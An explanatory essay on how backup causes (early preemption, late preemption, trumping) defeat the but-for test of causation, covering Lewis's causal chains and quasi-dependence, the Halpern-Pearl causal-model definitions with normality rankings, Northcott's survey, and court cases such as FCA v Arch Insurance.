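# Early, late and trumping preemption: three ways a backup cause defeats the but-for test

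## The but-for test and the problem of backup causes

Under the but-for test, an act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without the act. Lawyers also call this the *sine qua non* or necessary-condition test, and philosophers call the relation between the two events counterfactual dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea to David Hume, who included it in a definition of cause in 1748 but did not develop it. The philosopher David Lewis built the first influential theory on it in 1973.

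The but-for test is used most often in courtrooms. English and American lawyers usually split causation into two requirements, "cause in fact" and "proximate cause". The second is a looser question about whether the link is close enough for liability. For the first, the but-for test is by far the dominant one in both tort and criminal law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a case about employers who fired gay and transgender workers, describes the test as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes. Its example is a collision in which the defendant ran a red light and the plaintiff failed to signal a turn. The cars would not have collided without both faults, so each is a but-for cause, and neither driver can avoid liability just by blaming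 the other.

The test also clears people, often rightly. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 7 Interactive key cases* includes the case of a man who died of arsenic poisoning after a hospital had treated him negligently. He would have died whatever treatment he received, so on the but-for test the hospital's negligence did not cause his death.

Whether a result would have come about anyway seems to matter for blame and punishment, because people blame those who bring about a bad result more than those who merely try to, and courts punish them more. Some moral philosophers define harm by the same comparison, holding that an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it. A rule that forbids an automated system to cause harm needs a test of causing precise enough for a program to apply, and the but-for test is the natural first candidate because it fits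 into one short formula.

### What would have happened without the act

The test depends on a claim about something that did not happen. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the standard account of such claims, which uses possible worlds, or complete ways things might have gone. Roughly, "if A had been true, C would have been true" is true when some world with both A and C is more like the actual world than any world with A but not C.

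Resemblance has many dimensions, however, and a test for causation needs a more definite standard. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, give a procedure for finding out whether event e would have happened without an earlier event c. We take the complete physical state of the world at the time of c and change it only in the region where c occurs, and only enough to make c absent. We then work out how the new state would develop under the actual laws of nature. If e still occurs, it did not depend on c.

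The recipe keeps everything before c as it was, so it excludes what Lewis called backtracking, which is reasoning from the absence of c to the absence of c's own causes. People do backtrack in conversation. Collins and colleagues imagine someone who says that if he had pulled the trigger just now, there would have to have been nobody in the line of fire, since he is no murderer. The remark is sensible as a comment on his character but useless for working out what pulling the trigger would do to a person standing in front of the gun.

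Backtracking would also turn side effects into causes. A fall in air pressure makes a barometer drop and later brings a storm. Someone who backtracks can argue that if the barometer had not dropped, the pressure would not have fallen and there would have been no storm, so the barometer caused the storm. With the past held fixed, the first step of this argument fails, because the pressure still falls. The barometer doesn't drop because its needle sticks, and the storm still arrives.

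Lewis wanted to derive the ban on backtracking from resemblance between worlds rather than stipulate it. Suppose that Gretta cracks an egg into a pan at eight o'clock. A world in which she doesn't needs only one small violation of natural law, which Lewis called a "miracle", just before eight. But a world in which she never cracked the egg and which still matches ours from a few minutes past eight would seem to need many miracles to fake the traces: the shell in the bin, the egg on her fingers, her memory of cracking it. Adam Elga replied in 2000 that one is enough. Changing a few molecules in the pan at 8.05 and running the laws backwards gives a history in which a rotten egg slowly un-rots in the pan, with all the misleading traces in place. This history is extremely improbable, but it breaks no law apart from the one miracle. Collins and colleagues take the objection seriously, and their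 recipe avoids it by requiring that causes come before effects. That requirement causes some trouble with time travel, which matters little for ordinary questions about who did what harm.

A more practical difficulty is deciding what to imagine in the event's place. If the closest alternative to a conversation is an almost identical conversation, nearly all the effects of the first would still occur without it. Lewis proposed imagining the event cut cleanly out of history, but Collins and colleagues ask what that could mean, and whether it would leave a vacuum. In practice people imagine something normal, such as two friends reading or sitting quietly over lunch instead of talking. This is usually harmless, but the test's result can depend on the alternative chosen, particularly when it is unclear what the agent would otherwise have been doing.

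### Adding a backup

A factory fire discussed in the UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021) shows the but-for test working correctly. An employee negligently left some equipment switched on and unattended overnight before anyone had tested it. The equipment was defective, and the factory burnt down. With the same past, including the defect, there would have been no fire if the employee had switched the equipment off, so leaving it on was a but-for cause. The defect was also a but-for cause, because equipment without it could have been left on without starting a fire.

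Suppose we add an invented second employee, who came by later that evening intending to switch the equipment on if it was off. He found it running and went home. Without the first employee's negligence, he would have turned the equipment on and the factory would still have burned. It would also have burned without his visit, because the equipment was already running. Under the but-for test, the defect is still a cause of the fire, but neither employee's conduct is. The first employee's negligence fails the test only because the second employee was ready to switch the equipment on, even though she actually left it running and he never touched it.

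Both she and the hospital in the arsenic case can say that the harm would have happened anyway. This is a good defence for the hospital, because something other than its negligence killed the patient, but a bad one for her, because the fire came from the machine she left on. The but-for test gives the same result in both cases because it compares only the outcomes with and without the act, not how they came about.

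This structure is called preemption. One potential cause brings about the outcome, while a preempted cause, the backup, would have brought it about if the first had been absent. Preemption is easy to confuse with symmetric overdetermination, in which two sufficient causes bring about the outcome together and nothing distinguishes one as the backup. The UK Supreme Court gives the example of two hunters who fire at the same moment and both hit a hiker, when either bullet alone would have killed him instantly. Under the but-for test, neither shot caused his death, which the court considered plainly contrary to common sense.

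The but-for test gives the same answer in both kinds of case, but the right answers differ. In the factory, there is a fact about which employee's conduct led to the fire, and the test fails to identify it. There is no such fact about the hunters, and Lewis thought cases like theirs were a poor way to test any theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on law, Anglo-American courts hold both wrongdoers liable where each one's act was enough by itself, but in preemption they hold only the preempting party liable. The but-for test therefore can't be replaced with a rule that holds everyone liable whose act would have been enough. Such a rule gives the courts' answer for the hunters, but it also makes the second employee liable, who did nothing.

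Large sums of money can depend on these failures. In the insurance case, businesses had cover for losses from notifiable disease near their premises, within 25 miles in many policies, and had to close during the Covid-19 restrictions of 2020. The insurers argued that the Government would have imposed the same national measures even if there had been no cases within 25 miles of a given shop. The court accepted that it probably would have. But about twenty circles of that radius cover roughly all of England, and the same reasoning applies to each, so no area's cases would count as a cause of measures the Government took in response to all of them. Strictly, this is not symmetric overdetermination, because no single case of the disease was enough to trigger the restrictions. The court compared it to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough.

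The court kept the but-for test but rejected the claim that every cause must pass it. It agreed with the insurers that in the vast majority of cases an event that made no difference was not a cause. It thought the test's more common fault was that it counted too many things as causes. When a ship sinks with its cargo, for example, the decision to build the ship passes the test.

Preemption itself takes three forms, which differ in when, if ever, the backup stops.

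- In *early preemption*, the backup process stops before the main process has reached the outcome, as when the second employee goes home before the fire.
- In *late preemption*, the backup process is still running when the outcome occurs, and only the outcome stops it.
- In *trumping*, the backup process never stops, and both processes run to completion, but a law or rule makes the outcome respond to only one of them.

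Some current definitions of preemption are narrower. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as a pattern in which two routes could each have produced the outcome but only one is engaged, the other being "prevented from operating". That fits the factory case but not trumping, where nothing prevents the backup from operating. The difference matters for repairing the but-for test, because a repair designed for backups that are stopped may not work for backups that keep operating. This is true whether the repair uses Lewis's causal chains, which link cause to outcome through a series of dependent steps, or the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets the tester hold some other facts as they actually were.

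### Causal models

Much of the work on these cases now uses causal models. A causal model is a set of variables together with equations that say how the value of each is fixed by the values of others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a forest fire as an early example, and it needs only three variables. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not. MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and otherwise 0. FF is 1 if the forest burns, and otherwise 0. Circumstances outside the model settle L and MD. If lightning or a match is enough to burn the forest, the equation for the fire is

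FF = L ∨ MD

where ∨ means "or": FF takes the larger of the two values, and so equals 1 unless both are 0.

To work out what would have happened without the match, the modeller *intervenes*. The intervention, written MD ← 0, sets MD to 0 regardless of what normally fixes its value and leaves every other equation alone. The modeller then recalculates FF. X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if X = x and φ both actually hold, and setting X to some other value x′ would make φ false. Halpern writes the last condition as (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ, where M is the model and u is the outside circumstances.

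| What actually happened | Intervention | FF afterwards | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match only (L = 0, MD = 1) | MD ← 0 | 0 | Yes, the match |
| Match and lightning (L = 1, MD = 1) | MD ← 0 | 1 | No |
| Match and lightning (L = 1, MD = 1) | L ← 0 | 1 | No |

The equations run in only one direction. If a modeller sets FF ← 0, as though a cloudburst had soaked the forest, L and MD keep their values, so it doesn't follow that the arsonist stayed at home. This is another form of the ban on backtracking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens Judea Pearl's "surgical intervention" to the small miracle in Lewis's theory.

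No test that uses only the variables L, MD and FF can distinguish symmetric overdetermination from preemption. In symmetric overdetermination, the lightning fire and the match fire meet and burn the forest together. In preemption, the lightning fire consumes every tree before the match fire can spread, so the match is only a backup. All three variables equal 1 in both cases, and the equation is the same "or". Halpern describes a similar difficulty in an example where two people throw rocks at a bottle and one rock gets there first. He and Pearl dealt with it by adding a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle, which distinguishes the roles of the two throwers.

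## Two assassins: a backup stopped before it acts

Two shooters, A and B, agree that one of them will shoot a hated dictator at a public event. When he appears, both take aim. A pulls her trigger, and B sees her do it and holds his fire. A's bullet kills the dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this story to introduce preemption. It is a case of early preemption because B gives up before A's bullet reaches the dictator.

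A's taking aim fails the but-for test. If she had not taken aim, B would have fired and the dictator would still have died. B's taking aim fails it too, because A would have shot the dictator anyway. The dictator dies if either assassin acts alone and lives if neither acts, so the two acts get the same result on the test even though only A killed him.

### Lewis's causal chain

Lewis dealt with this problem in the same 1973 paper that set out his theory, by letting a cause reach its effect in stages. A causal chain is a finite series of separate events that actually happened, in which each event after the first counterfactually depends on the one before. Lewis defined event c as a cause of event e if and only if a causal chain leads from c to e. A chain can have a single link, so everything that passes the but-for test is still a cause.

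For the assassins, the chain needs an event in the middle, and A's bullet in mid-air will do.

1. The bullet in flight depends on A's taking aim. Without that, B would have fired, but this particular bullet would not have been in the air.
2. The death depends on the bullet in flight. By this time B has decided not to shoot, so without A's bullet nothing would have hit the dictator.
3. A chain therefore runs from A's taking aim, through the bullet, to the death, and her taking aim is a cause of it.

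No such chain runs from B to the death. His taking aim had some effects, since he could hold his fire only because he had been about to shoot, but the death does not depend on any of them.

Step 2 relies on the ban on backtracking. Someone who backtracks would argue that if the bullet had not been in the air, A could not have fired. B would then not have seen her fire, so he would have fired, and the dictator would have died anyway. On this reasoning the death does not depend on the bullet, and the chain breaks. If we hold the past fixed instead, A has still fired and B has still held back, so when the bullet vanishes in flight, the dictator lives.

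The middle event has to come after the backup has stopped and before the outcome. A's finger tightening on the trigger would be too early, because B was still ready to fire then. Step 2 also holds only if B has given up for good. If B would have aimed again on seeing the dictator unhurt, the death would not depend on A's bullet at any point in its flight, and A's act would not be a cause under Lewis's definition.

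### The boulder and the hiker

Lewis's definition counts a chain of dependences as causation even if the last event does not depend on the first. Collins explains in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* that statements about what would have happened are not transitive. If A had not taken aim, there would have been no bullet in the air, and if there had been no bullet in the air, the dictator would have lived. It does not follow that the dictator would have lived if A had not taken aim, because the first statement concerns a situation in which B is still ready to shoot, and the second concerns one in which B has already given up.

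Lewis's definition makes causation transitive, so if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. This suits historians, who often explain an event by tracing it back through several earlier causes, but it also has consequences that are hard to accept. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder comes loose above a mountain trail. A hiker sees it coming, ducks, and walks on. The boulder causes him to duck, and ducking causes him to walk on, because otherwise the boulder would have hit him. By transitivity, the boulder causes him to walk on, even though he would also have walked on if it had never come loose.

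Some apparent counterexamples to transitivity are easier to answer. Douglas Ehring described a man who throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple. The flame ignites something nearby, but the salts do not seem to have caused the ignition. L.A. Paul answers that the salts caused the flame to be purple, while the flame's touching the material caused the ignition. These are different aspects of the flame, so the two causal links do not form a chain. This answer does not apply to the hiker, because his ducking is both the effect of the boulder and the cause of his walking on.

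Lewis accepted that the boulder was a cause. He pointed out that in most of these examples, an event of a kind that usually prevents some outcome instead sets off something that counters the threat. People confuse what boulders generally do with what this one did. He thought that if they kept to the particular case, they would have to agree that the boulder caused the hiker to walk on.

This plausibly explains why the conclusion sounds wrong, but it gives little reason to think the conclusion is right. The hiker would have walked on without the boulder, just as the dictator would have died without A. Lewis's definition departs from the but-for test in both cases, but people with no theory to defend think it should do so only in A's case. His best reason for insisting on transitivity was that he needed it to handle the assassins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same connection,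 noting that a theory that could handle preemption another way could reject the conclusion about the boulder.

### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Causal models provide another way. Under Halpern's modified definition, X = x is a cause of an outcome φ in a model M and outside circumstances u if it meets three conditions. X can be one variable or several taken together.

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the outcome both actually happened.
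- AC2(aᵐ): there is a set of variables W, whose actual values are w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. In other words, the outcome disappears if we change X while holding W at the values it actually had.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause. AC3 also matters when lightning and a match both burn the forest. Only removing both would prevent the fire, so the cause is the pair, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause".

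AC2(aᵐ) repairs the but-for test by letting the tester hold some facts, W, as they actually were. If W is empty, the condition is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause still counts. The versions that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001 and 2005 also let the tester give W values that it never had, such as supposing that B had stayed at home. But the tester could equally suppose that A had not fired, and then the death would seem to depend on B's being ready. Both versions therefore needed a further clause to exclude such results, and critics found counterexamples to each. Allowing only actual values makes that clause unnecessary. Halpern defends the restriction on the grounds that people arguing about which of two candidates was the cause point to what actually happened.

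The equations for the assassins come from Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, where the story is about poisoned coffee. Let A be 1 if A shoots, B be 1 if B shoots, and D be 1 if the dictator dies. Then

A = 1
B = ¬A
D = A ∨ B

where ¬ means "not", so that B shoots exactly when A does not.

| Intervention | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
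| A ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A ← 0, with B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the plain but-for test, which A's shot fails. In the third row, W contains B, so B is held at its actual value of 0. The dictator then survives, so A's shot is a cause.

B's shot cannot be a cause under AC1, because he never fired. To test whether his readiness is a cause, the model needs a variable for it, R, with B = ¬A ∧ R, where ∧ means "and". Setting R to 0 makes no difference to the death while A is 1, and the test does not allow A to be held at 0 as a background fact, because A fired. So B's readiness is not a cause either.

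The result depends on giving A and B separate variables. Hitchcock warns against using a single variable that is 1 if the first assassin acts and 0 if the backup does. Only one of them acts because the first prevents the second, and a model should show this prevention instead of making it logically impossible for both to act. A single variable would also leave nothing to hold fixed, because removing A's shot would mean putting B's in its place.

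Lewis and Halpern both get their answer by holding B's restraint fixed. Lewis holds the past fixed, and B had already held back before the bullet was in mid-air. Halpern holds B's restraint fixed directly and considers what would have happened if A had not fired and B had still held back. This is a strange thing to suppose, since B held back only because A fired. But Halpern's test needs no intermediate event and does not make causation transitive.

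In the boulder example, let F be 1 if the boulder falls, K be 1 if the hiker ducks and S be 1 if he walks on, with K = F and S = ¬F ∨ K. If F is set to 0, he walks on whether K is 0 or 1, so the fall does not cause him to walk on, even though it causes him to duck and ducking causes him to walk on.

### Same equations, opposite judgements

Freezing a fact that depends on the act can also give the wrong answer. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, describe two bodyguards who want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in their employer's drink. The second waits until the antidote is in and then adds the poison, which he would not have done otherwise. The employer drinks the harmless mixture and lives.

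Most people say that the antidote did not cause him to survive, because adding it brought about the only threat to his life. Let A now be 1 if the first bodyguard adds the antidote, P be 1 if the second adds the poison, and V be 1 if the victim survives. The equations are P = A and V = A ∨ ¬P. Writing B for ¬P gives B = ¬A and V = A ∨ B, which are the assassins' equations with survival in place of death. If we hold the poison at its actual value and remove the antidote, he dies, so under the definition the antidote is a cause of his survival. Halpern and Hitchcock used the 2005 version, but the modified one gives the same result because the poison was actually in the drink.

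The boulder example has the same problem in a slightly more detailed model. Suppose we add a variable H for whether the boulder reaches the hiker's head, with H = F, and let him walk on if H is 0 or he ducks. If we hold H at 1 and set F to 0, the boulder is at head height without having fallen, and the hiker doesn't duck because he saw no reason to. It hits him, so the fall is again a cause of his walking on. Dropping transitivity therefore avoids Lewis's conclusion only in some models.

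No definition that looks only at the equations can call A's shot a cause without also calling the antidote a cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations". He and Hitchcock added a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. "Normal" covers what is usual, what morality or law requires, and how things are supposed to function. Some situations may be impossible to compare. Something then counts as a cause only if the imagined situation in which the outcome disappears is at least as normal as what actually happened. This condition formalises an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that people undo an event in imagination by changing what was exceptional about it, not what was routine.

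In the assassins case, the imagined situation is one in which nobody shoots. This is more normal than a murder, so A's shot is still a cause. In the bodyguards case, the imagined situation is a drink with poison and no antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock say that we have to rank whole ways of behaving here, because the second bodyguard's behaviour depends on the first's. The most normal is never adding poison, the next is adding it only after the antidote, and the least normal is adding it regardless. The imagined situation needs a second bodyguard who adds poison regardless, and so is a murderer and not merely a fraud. It is therefore less normal than the actual situation, and the antidote is not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock reject ranking the situations by the number of strange substances in the drink, which would make the antidote a cause.

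This is less arbitrary than it may look, because the same reasoning supports the verdict on A. A man who does not shoot in any circumstances is more normal than one who waits to see whether he is needed. Still, a different ranking would give a different answer, so a lawyer who relied on one would have to argue for it. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the answer depends on the ranking. They reply to the charge of subjectivity that the equations describe an objective causal structure, while judgements about what caused a particular outcome are after-the-fact attributions of responsibility, in which norms have a proper place.

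Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser found experimental evidence that norms affect such judgements. They told people about a receptionist who ran out of pens after an administrative assistant, who was allowed to take them, and a professor, who was not, each took one. On a scale from −3 to +3, people gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant. However, both acts were but-for causes, so the experiment shows how people choose between causes that pass the but-for test, not how they judge a cause that fails it.

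Halpern and Hitchcock mention in passing a difficulty with applying the repair to a no-harm rule. If the relevant norm is "don't cause problems", we can't tell whether an act broke it until we know what the act caused. The ranking would have to come from some other norm, such as a law against poisoning or a rule about who may take the pens.

### Two defences of the plain test

Most philosophers think that cases like the assassins refute the plain but-for test as a definition of causation. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, call them "direct counterexamples". David Coady and Robert Northcott disagree. Coady accepts that A's shot caused the death but argues that it passes the test, while Northcott accepts that the shot fails the test and concludes that it was not a cause.

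In *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation*, Coady (1999) writes, "There is no such thing as preemption." He thinks that every supposed example is either symmetric overdetermination or a case in which the effect does depend on the cause, and that context usually settles which. His argument depends on what counts as the same event. If "the death" means any death of the dictator at about that time, it would have happened without A, and her act and B's have the same causal status. But "the death" can also mean a death that could only have happened exactly when and how it did. B would have killed the dictator with a different bullet, so that death would not have occurred without A, and her shot is an ordinary but-for cause of it.

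Events defined so strictly are usually called fragile, and they have too many causes. Collins repeats Lewis's example of a man who eats some pudding and then takes a poison that kills more slowly and painfully on a full stomach. He would have died more quickly without the pudding, so his death, if fragile, depends on the pudding, which nobody would call a cause of it. Coady answers that the standard shifts with the conversation and that ordinary standards are moderate. But a moderate standard seems unlikely to help with the assassins. They stood side by side and aimed at the same man, so B's shot might have produced almost exactly the same death, while the pudding made a noticeable difference. Any standard strict enough to make A's shot a cause would probably include the pudding as well. It could also count the hospital's negligence as a cause in the arsenic case, if proper treatment would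 have changed the hour of the patient's death without saving him.

Coady sees a further problem with effects such as the victim's funeral, which might have been exactly the same whoever shot him. He suggests an event that by its nature gets its energy from its actual sources, so that a funeral with a different history would be a different funeral. But then the dependence on A follows from how we defined the event, and Coady admits that the link may look logical rather than causal. He finally says it isn't clear that we need A's act to be a cause of the funeral at all. That answer might be acceptable for funerals, whose causes courts are rarely asked about, but it is less convincing for financial losses. If one thief empties an account that another was about to empty, the balance is zero either way, and the owner will want to say that the first thief caused the loss.

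*Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation* (Northcott 2021) starts from a survey. About forty people read each of several short stories in which one event preempts another, and rated a causal statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree).

| Story | Statement rated | Backup | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorites | The first rock caused the window to shatter | A second rock just behind it | 2.24 |
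| Hotel Coupon | Fred's returning his unused coupon enabled a new guest to get a free drink | The receptionist's supply of coupons | 5.59 |
| Baseball Fielder | The fielder's catch prevented the ball from reaching the moon | Gravity | 5.80 |
| War | Little's first strike caused the war with Big | Big's planned invasion | 5.02 |
| Soccer | Bad weather, which ended the match early, caused John's victory | The goal he was about to score | 4.62 |

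People accepted the preempting event as a cause only in the first story. Northcott argues that the stories have the same structure, so some of these judgements must be wrong, and that the wrong one is about the meteorites. Overdetermination is rare, so people may use a rule of thumb that picks out whatever would normally produce the effect. The rule misleads them when there is a backup, unless the story makes it obvious that the effect would have happened anyway. Northcott prefers this explanation because researchers in medicine and the social sciences look for causes by asking what difference a factor makes. The rival definitions are also complicated, and one takes three pages to state.

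The survey shows that "preempting events are causes" is not a safe generalisation, but not which judgements to give up. Northcott says in a footnote that the results fit the opposite reading equally well, with people right about the meteorites and wrong about the rest. The wording also varied, as the coupon question asked about enabling and the baseball question about preventing. In his own experiments, both changes shifted the ratings, and the switch from causing to preventing shifted them by almost 2.5 points.

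Hotel Coupon is the closest of the five to the assassins, since the receptionist never reaches for another coupon. The normality condition can separate the two cases without calling either judgement an illusion. We can make the free drink depend on Fred only by imagining that he kept his coupon and that the receptionist then refused one to a guest entitled to it. That is less normal than what happened, so Fred's act is not a cause. Imagining that B doesn't shoot requires nothing abnormal. Northcott allows that such an account might be made to fit his results, but he would treat it as part of the psychology of causal judgement and keep the definition of causation simple.

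The simple view is hardest to defend where blame is concerned. Northcott considers two vandals who throw bricks at a window, with one brick arriving just before the other. On his view, the first brick did not cause the window to break, although its thrower seems responsible. He replies that responsibility also depends on intentions and on the risks people take. But both vandals could have the same intentions and take the same risks, even though only one of them broke the window.

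The plain but-for test is still right for some purposes. It correctly shows that a security officer who can stop only A will not save the dictator. But whether A made a difference is the wrong test for a court that must decide after the shooting which assassin killed him.

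## Two rocks and a bottle: a backup stopped only by the harm

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and a moment later Billy's rock flies through where the bottle had stood. His aim is as good as hers, so he would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. Ned Hall's story is the standard example of late preemption. Billy is a backup like the second assassin, but he does throw, and his rock fails to break the bottle only because Suzy's has already broken it.

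Neither throw passes the but-for test, although most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle. Northcott's respondents likewise said that the first of two meteorites to reach a window broke it. More serious harms can have this structure too. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, mention two fires advancing on a house. The first to arrive burns it down, and many juries would call that fire the cause of the damage even if the second would certainly have destroyed the house. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a man who is stabbed and poisoned, and dies of the stabbing before the poison takes effect.

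### Where the causal chain breaks

Lewis connected the first assassin to the dictator's death through her bullet in mid-air. The same method fails for Suzy's rock.

1. The rock in mid-flight depends on Suzy's throw. Without the throw, that rock would not have been in the air.
2. The shattering does not depend on the rock in mid-flight. If the rock had vanished, Billy's would have arrived a moment later and broken the bottle.

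Choosing a later event does not help, because Billy's rock stays on course until the bottle breaks. In late preemption the outcome itself stops the backup, so there is no time between the two. The ban on backtracking made the first assassin a cause by holding fixed her partner's decision not to shoot, but here it holds fixed the flight of Billy's rock, so the bottle would still break without the other rock.

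Lewis's 1973 definition therefore counts neither throw as a cause of the shattering. In 1986 he distinguished early from late preemption and looked for another way to deal with late cases.

### Counting a later shattering as a different event

Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered slightly later. If we count that as a different shattering, treating the event as fragile in the way Coady's defence of the but-for test requires, then Suzy's throw is an ordinary but-for cause of the actual shattering. Billy's throw is not, because without it the bottle would have shattered at the same moment and in the same way.

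Treating events as fragile works better for the rocks than for the assassins, whose shots might have produced almost identical deaths. The rocks arrive at different times, so the second rock would have shattered the bottle at a different time from the first, and a fragile shattering at a different time is a different event.

Lewis still rejected the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons. First, the idea goes against the way people usually treat events, since they say that a concert started late without thinking that a different concert took place. Second, it creates many false causes, such as the poisoned man's pudding, or the whole dinner that replaces the pudding in the encyclopedia's version of the example.

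One response is to specify the outcome more exactly. Halpern and Pearl do this with an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and lightning sets the forest on fire in June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. Bennett thought that no theory should persuade us that delaying a fire is causing one. Halpern and Pearl use a variable F that is 0 if there is no fire, 1 if there is a fire in May and 2 if there is one in June. On their definition, the storms are a cause of both F = 2 and "F = 1 or F = 2", but the April rain is a cause only of F = 2. The rain caused the fire to be in June instead of May, but it did not cause the forest to burn.

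The same treatment works for the dinner, which made the man's death slow but did not make him die. But it gives the wrong answer about Suzy. Her throw would be a cause of the bottle's breaking now instead of a second from now, but not a cause of its breaking, so it would have the same status as the April rain.

Suzy made the outcome happen sooner, while the rain and the dinner made it happen later, so a rule that counted only acts that hasten an outcome would include her and exclude them. Halpern and Pearl reject any definition based on hastening or delaying, an approach they attribute to L.A. Paul, because an act can cause an outcome without changing its timing. Suppose Joe had planned to drink a chocolate cocktail from the bottle on Tuesday night and now cannot. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy would have broken the bottle a moment later, and Joe would have missed his drink at exactly the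 same time and in the same way. Yet if Suzy broke the bottle, it seems that she also caused him to miss his drink.

Treating the missed drink as fragile does not help, since nothing about it would have been different without Suzy's throw. A chain through the fragile shattering also fails, because a slightly later shattering would still have kept Joe from his drink. Like the owner of the emptied bank account, people usually mind that a thing is gone when they need it and care little about exactly when it went. A defender of the but-for test could follow Coady's remarks on funerals and deny that Suzy caused Joe to miss his drink. But Billy didn't cause it either, so neither rock-thrower would have caused the loss.

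### The same throw without Billy

Lewis's own proposal in 1986 was *quasi-dependence*. It starts from a second scene in which Suzy throws her rock and shatters the bottle in exactly the same way, but Billy and his rock are absent. In that scene the shattering depends on her throw, because nothing else would have broken the bottle. The process from her throw to the shattering, considered in itself, is the same in both scenes, so Lewis said that the shattering in the original scene *quasi-depends* on her throw.

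Billy's throw does not qualify as a cause in the same way. If we take Suzy out and leave Billy in, his rock breaks the bottle, but this is not a copy of what his rock actually did, which was to fly through the empty space where the bottle had been.

Lewis then redefined a causal chain as a series of events in which each step is either a real dependence or a quasi-dependence. The new definition also handles the assassins, since we can compare A's shot with an identical shot fired when B is not there. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the definition no longer needs transitivity for this case, because the outcome quasi-depends directly on its cause once the backup is removed. Lewis could therefore have dropped his conclusion about the boulder and the hiker. Quasi-dependence also seems to give the right answer about the cocktail, because without Billy, Joe's missed drink would have depended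 on Suzy.

Lewis nevertheless endorsed the idea only cautiously. Caution is warranted because the idea depends on saying what a process is like in itself, apart from its surroundings. The copy has to leave out Billy but include everything that lets Suzy's rock break the bottle. A copy of the whole scene would include Billy, while a copy of the throw alone would not guarantee that the bottle breaks. By 2000, according to Halpern and Pearl, Lewis had stopped trying to define such a process formally.

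Omissions are harder still. In another of Hall's stories, a doctor forgets to treat a patient on Monday, and the patient is still ill on Tuesday. The omission passes the but-for test, so Lewis's theory can handle it. But suppose a colleague would have cancelled the treatment if the doctor had ordered it. The omission now fails the test, and there is no obvious process from the doctor's inaction to the illness that we could copy into a scene without the colleague. Lewis came to accept that absences can be causes, as when a gardener doesn't water the plants and they die, so his theory had to address such cases.

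Quasi-dependence also departs from Lewis's original idea that a cause makes a difference to what happens. Suzy's throw makes no difference to whether this bottle breaks, but it is a cause under the new definition because a throw like it makes a difference somewhere else. Lewis remained dissatisfied with his treatment of late preemption, and quasi-dependence also failed in trumping cases, so he proposed a new theory in 2000.

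### A variable for each hit

A causal model can keep Billy in the scene. The simplest one has three variables: ST is 1 if Suzy throws, BT is 1 if Billy throws, and BS is 1 if the bottle shatters. Either rock is enough, so

BS = ST ∨ BT

Like the three-variable model of the forest fire, this model does not distinguish a cause from a backup, because swapping ST and BT changes nothing. Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, each throw is a cause. Under the modified definition, the cause is the two throws together, as it was with the lightning and the match. Either answer would be reasonable if the rocks had hit the bottle at the same moment, and nothing in the model rules that out.

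One way to add the missing information is to let BS take three values: 0 if the bottle survives, 1 if Suzy's rock shatters it, and 2 if Billy's does. Suzy's throw is then a cause of BS = 1 and Billy's is not. But Halpern and Pearl say this "borders on cheating", because the modeller has to know which rock caused the shattering before choosing the value.

They prefer to add two variables. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. The equations are

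SH = ST
BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
BS = SH ∨ BH

| Intervention | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0, with BH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails because Billy's rock hits the bottle when she doesn't throw. In the third row, she still doesn't throw, but we hold BH at its actual value of 0. The bottle survives, so her throw is a cause under the modified definition.

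No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause. The bottle survives only if SH and BH are both 0, but Suzy threw and her rock hit, so SH is 1 whether we hold it fixed or compute it from the equations. The two throws together no longer count as a cause either, because Suzy's is enough by itself and the definition allows no unnecessary parts in a cause.

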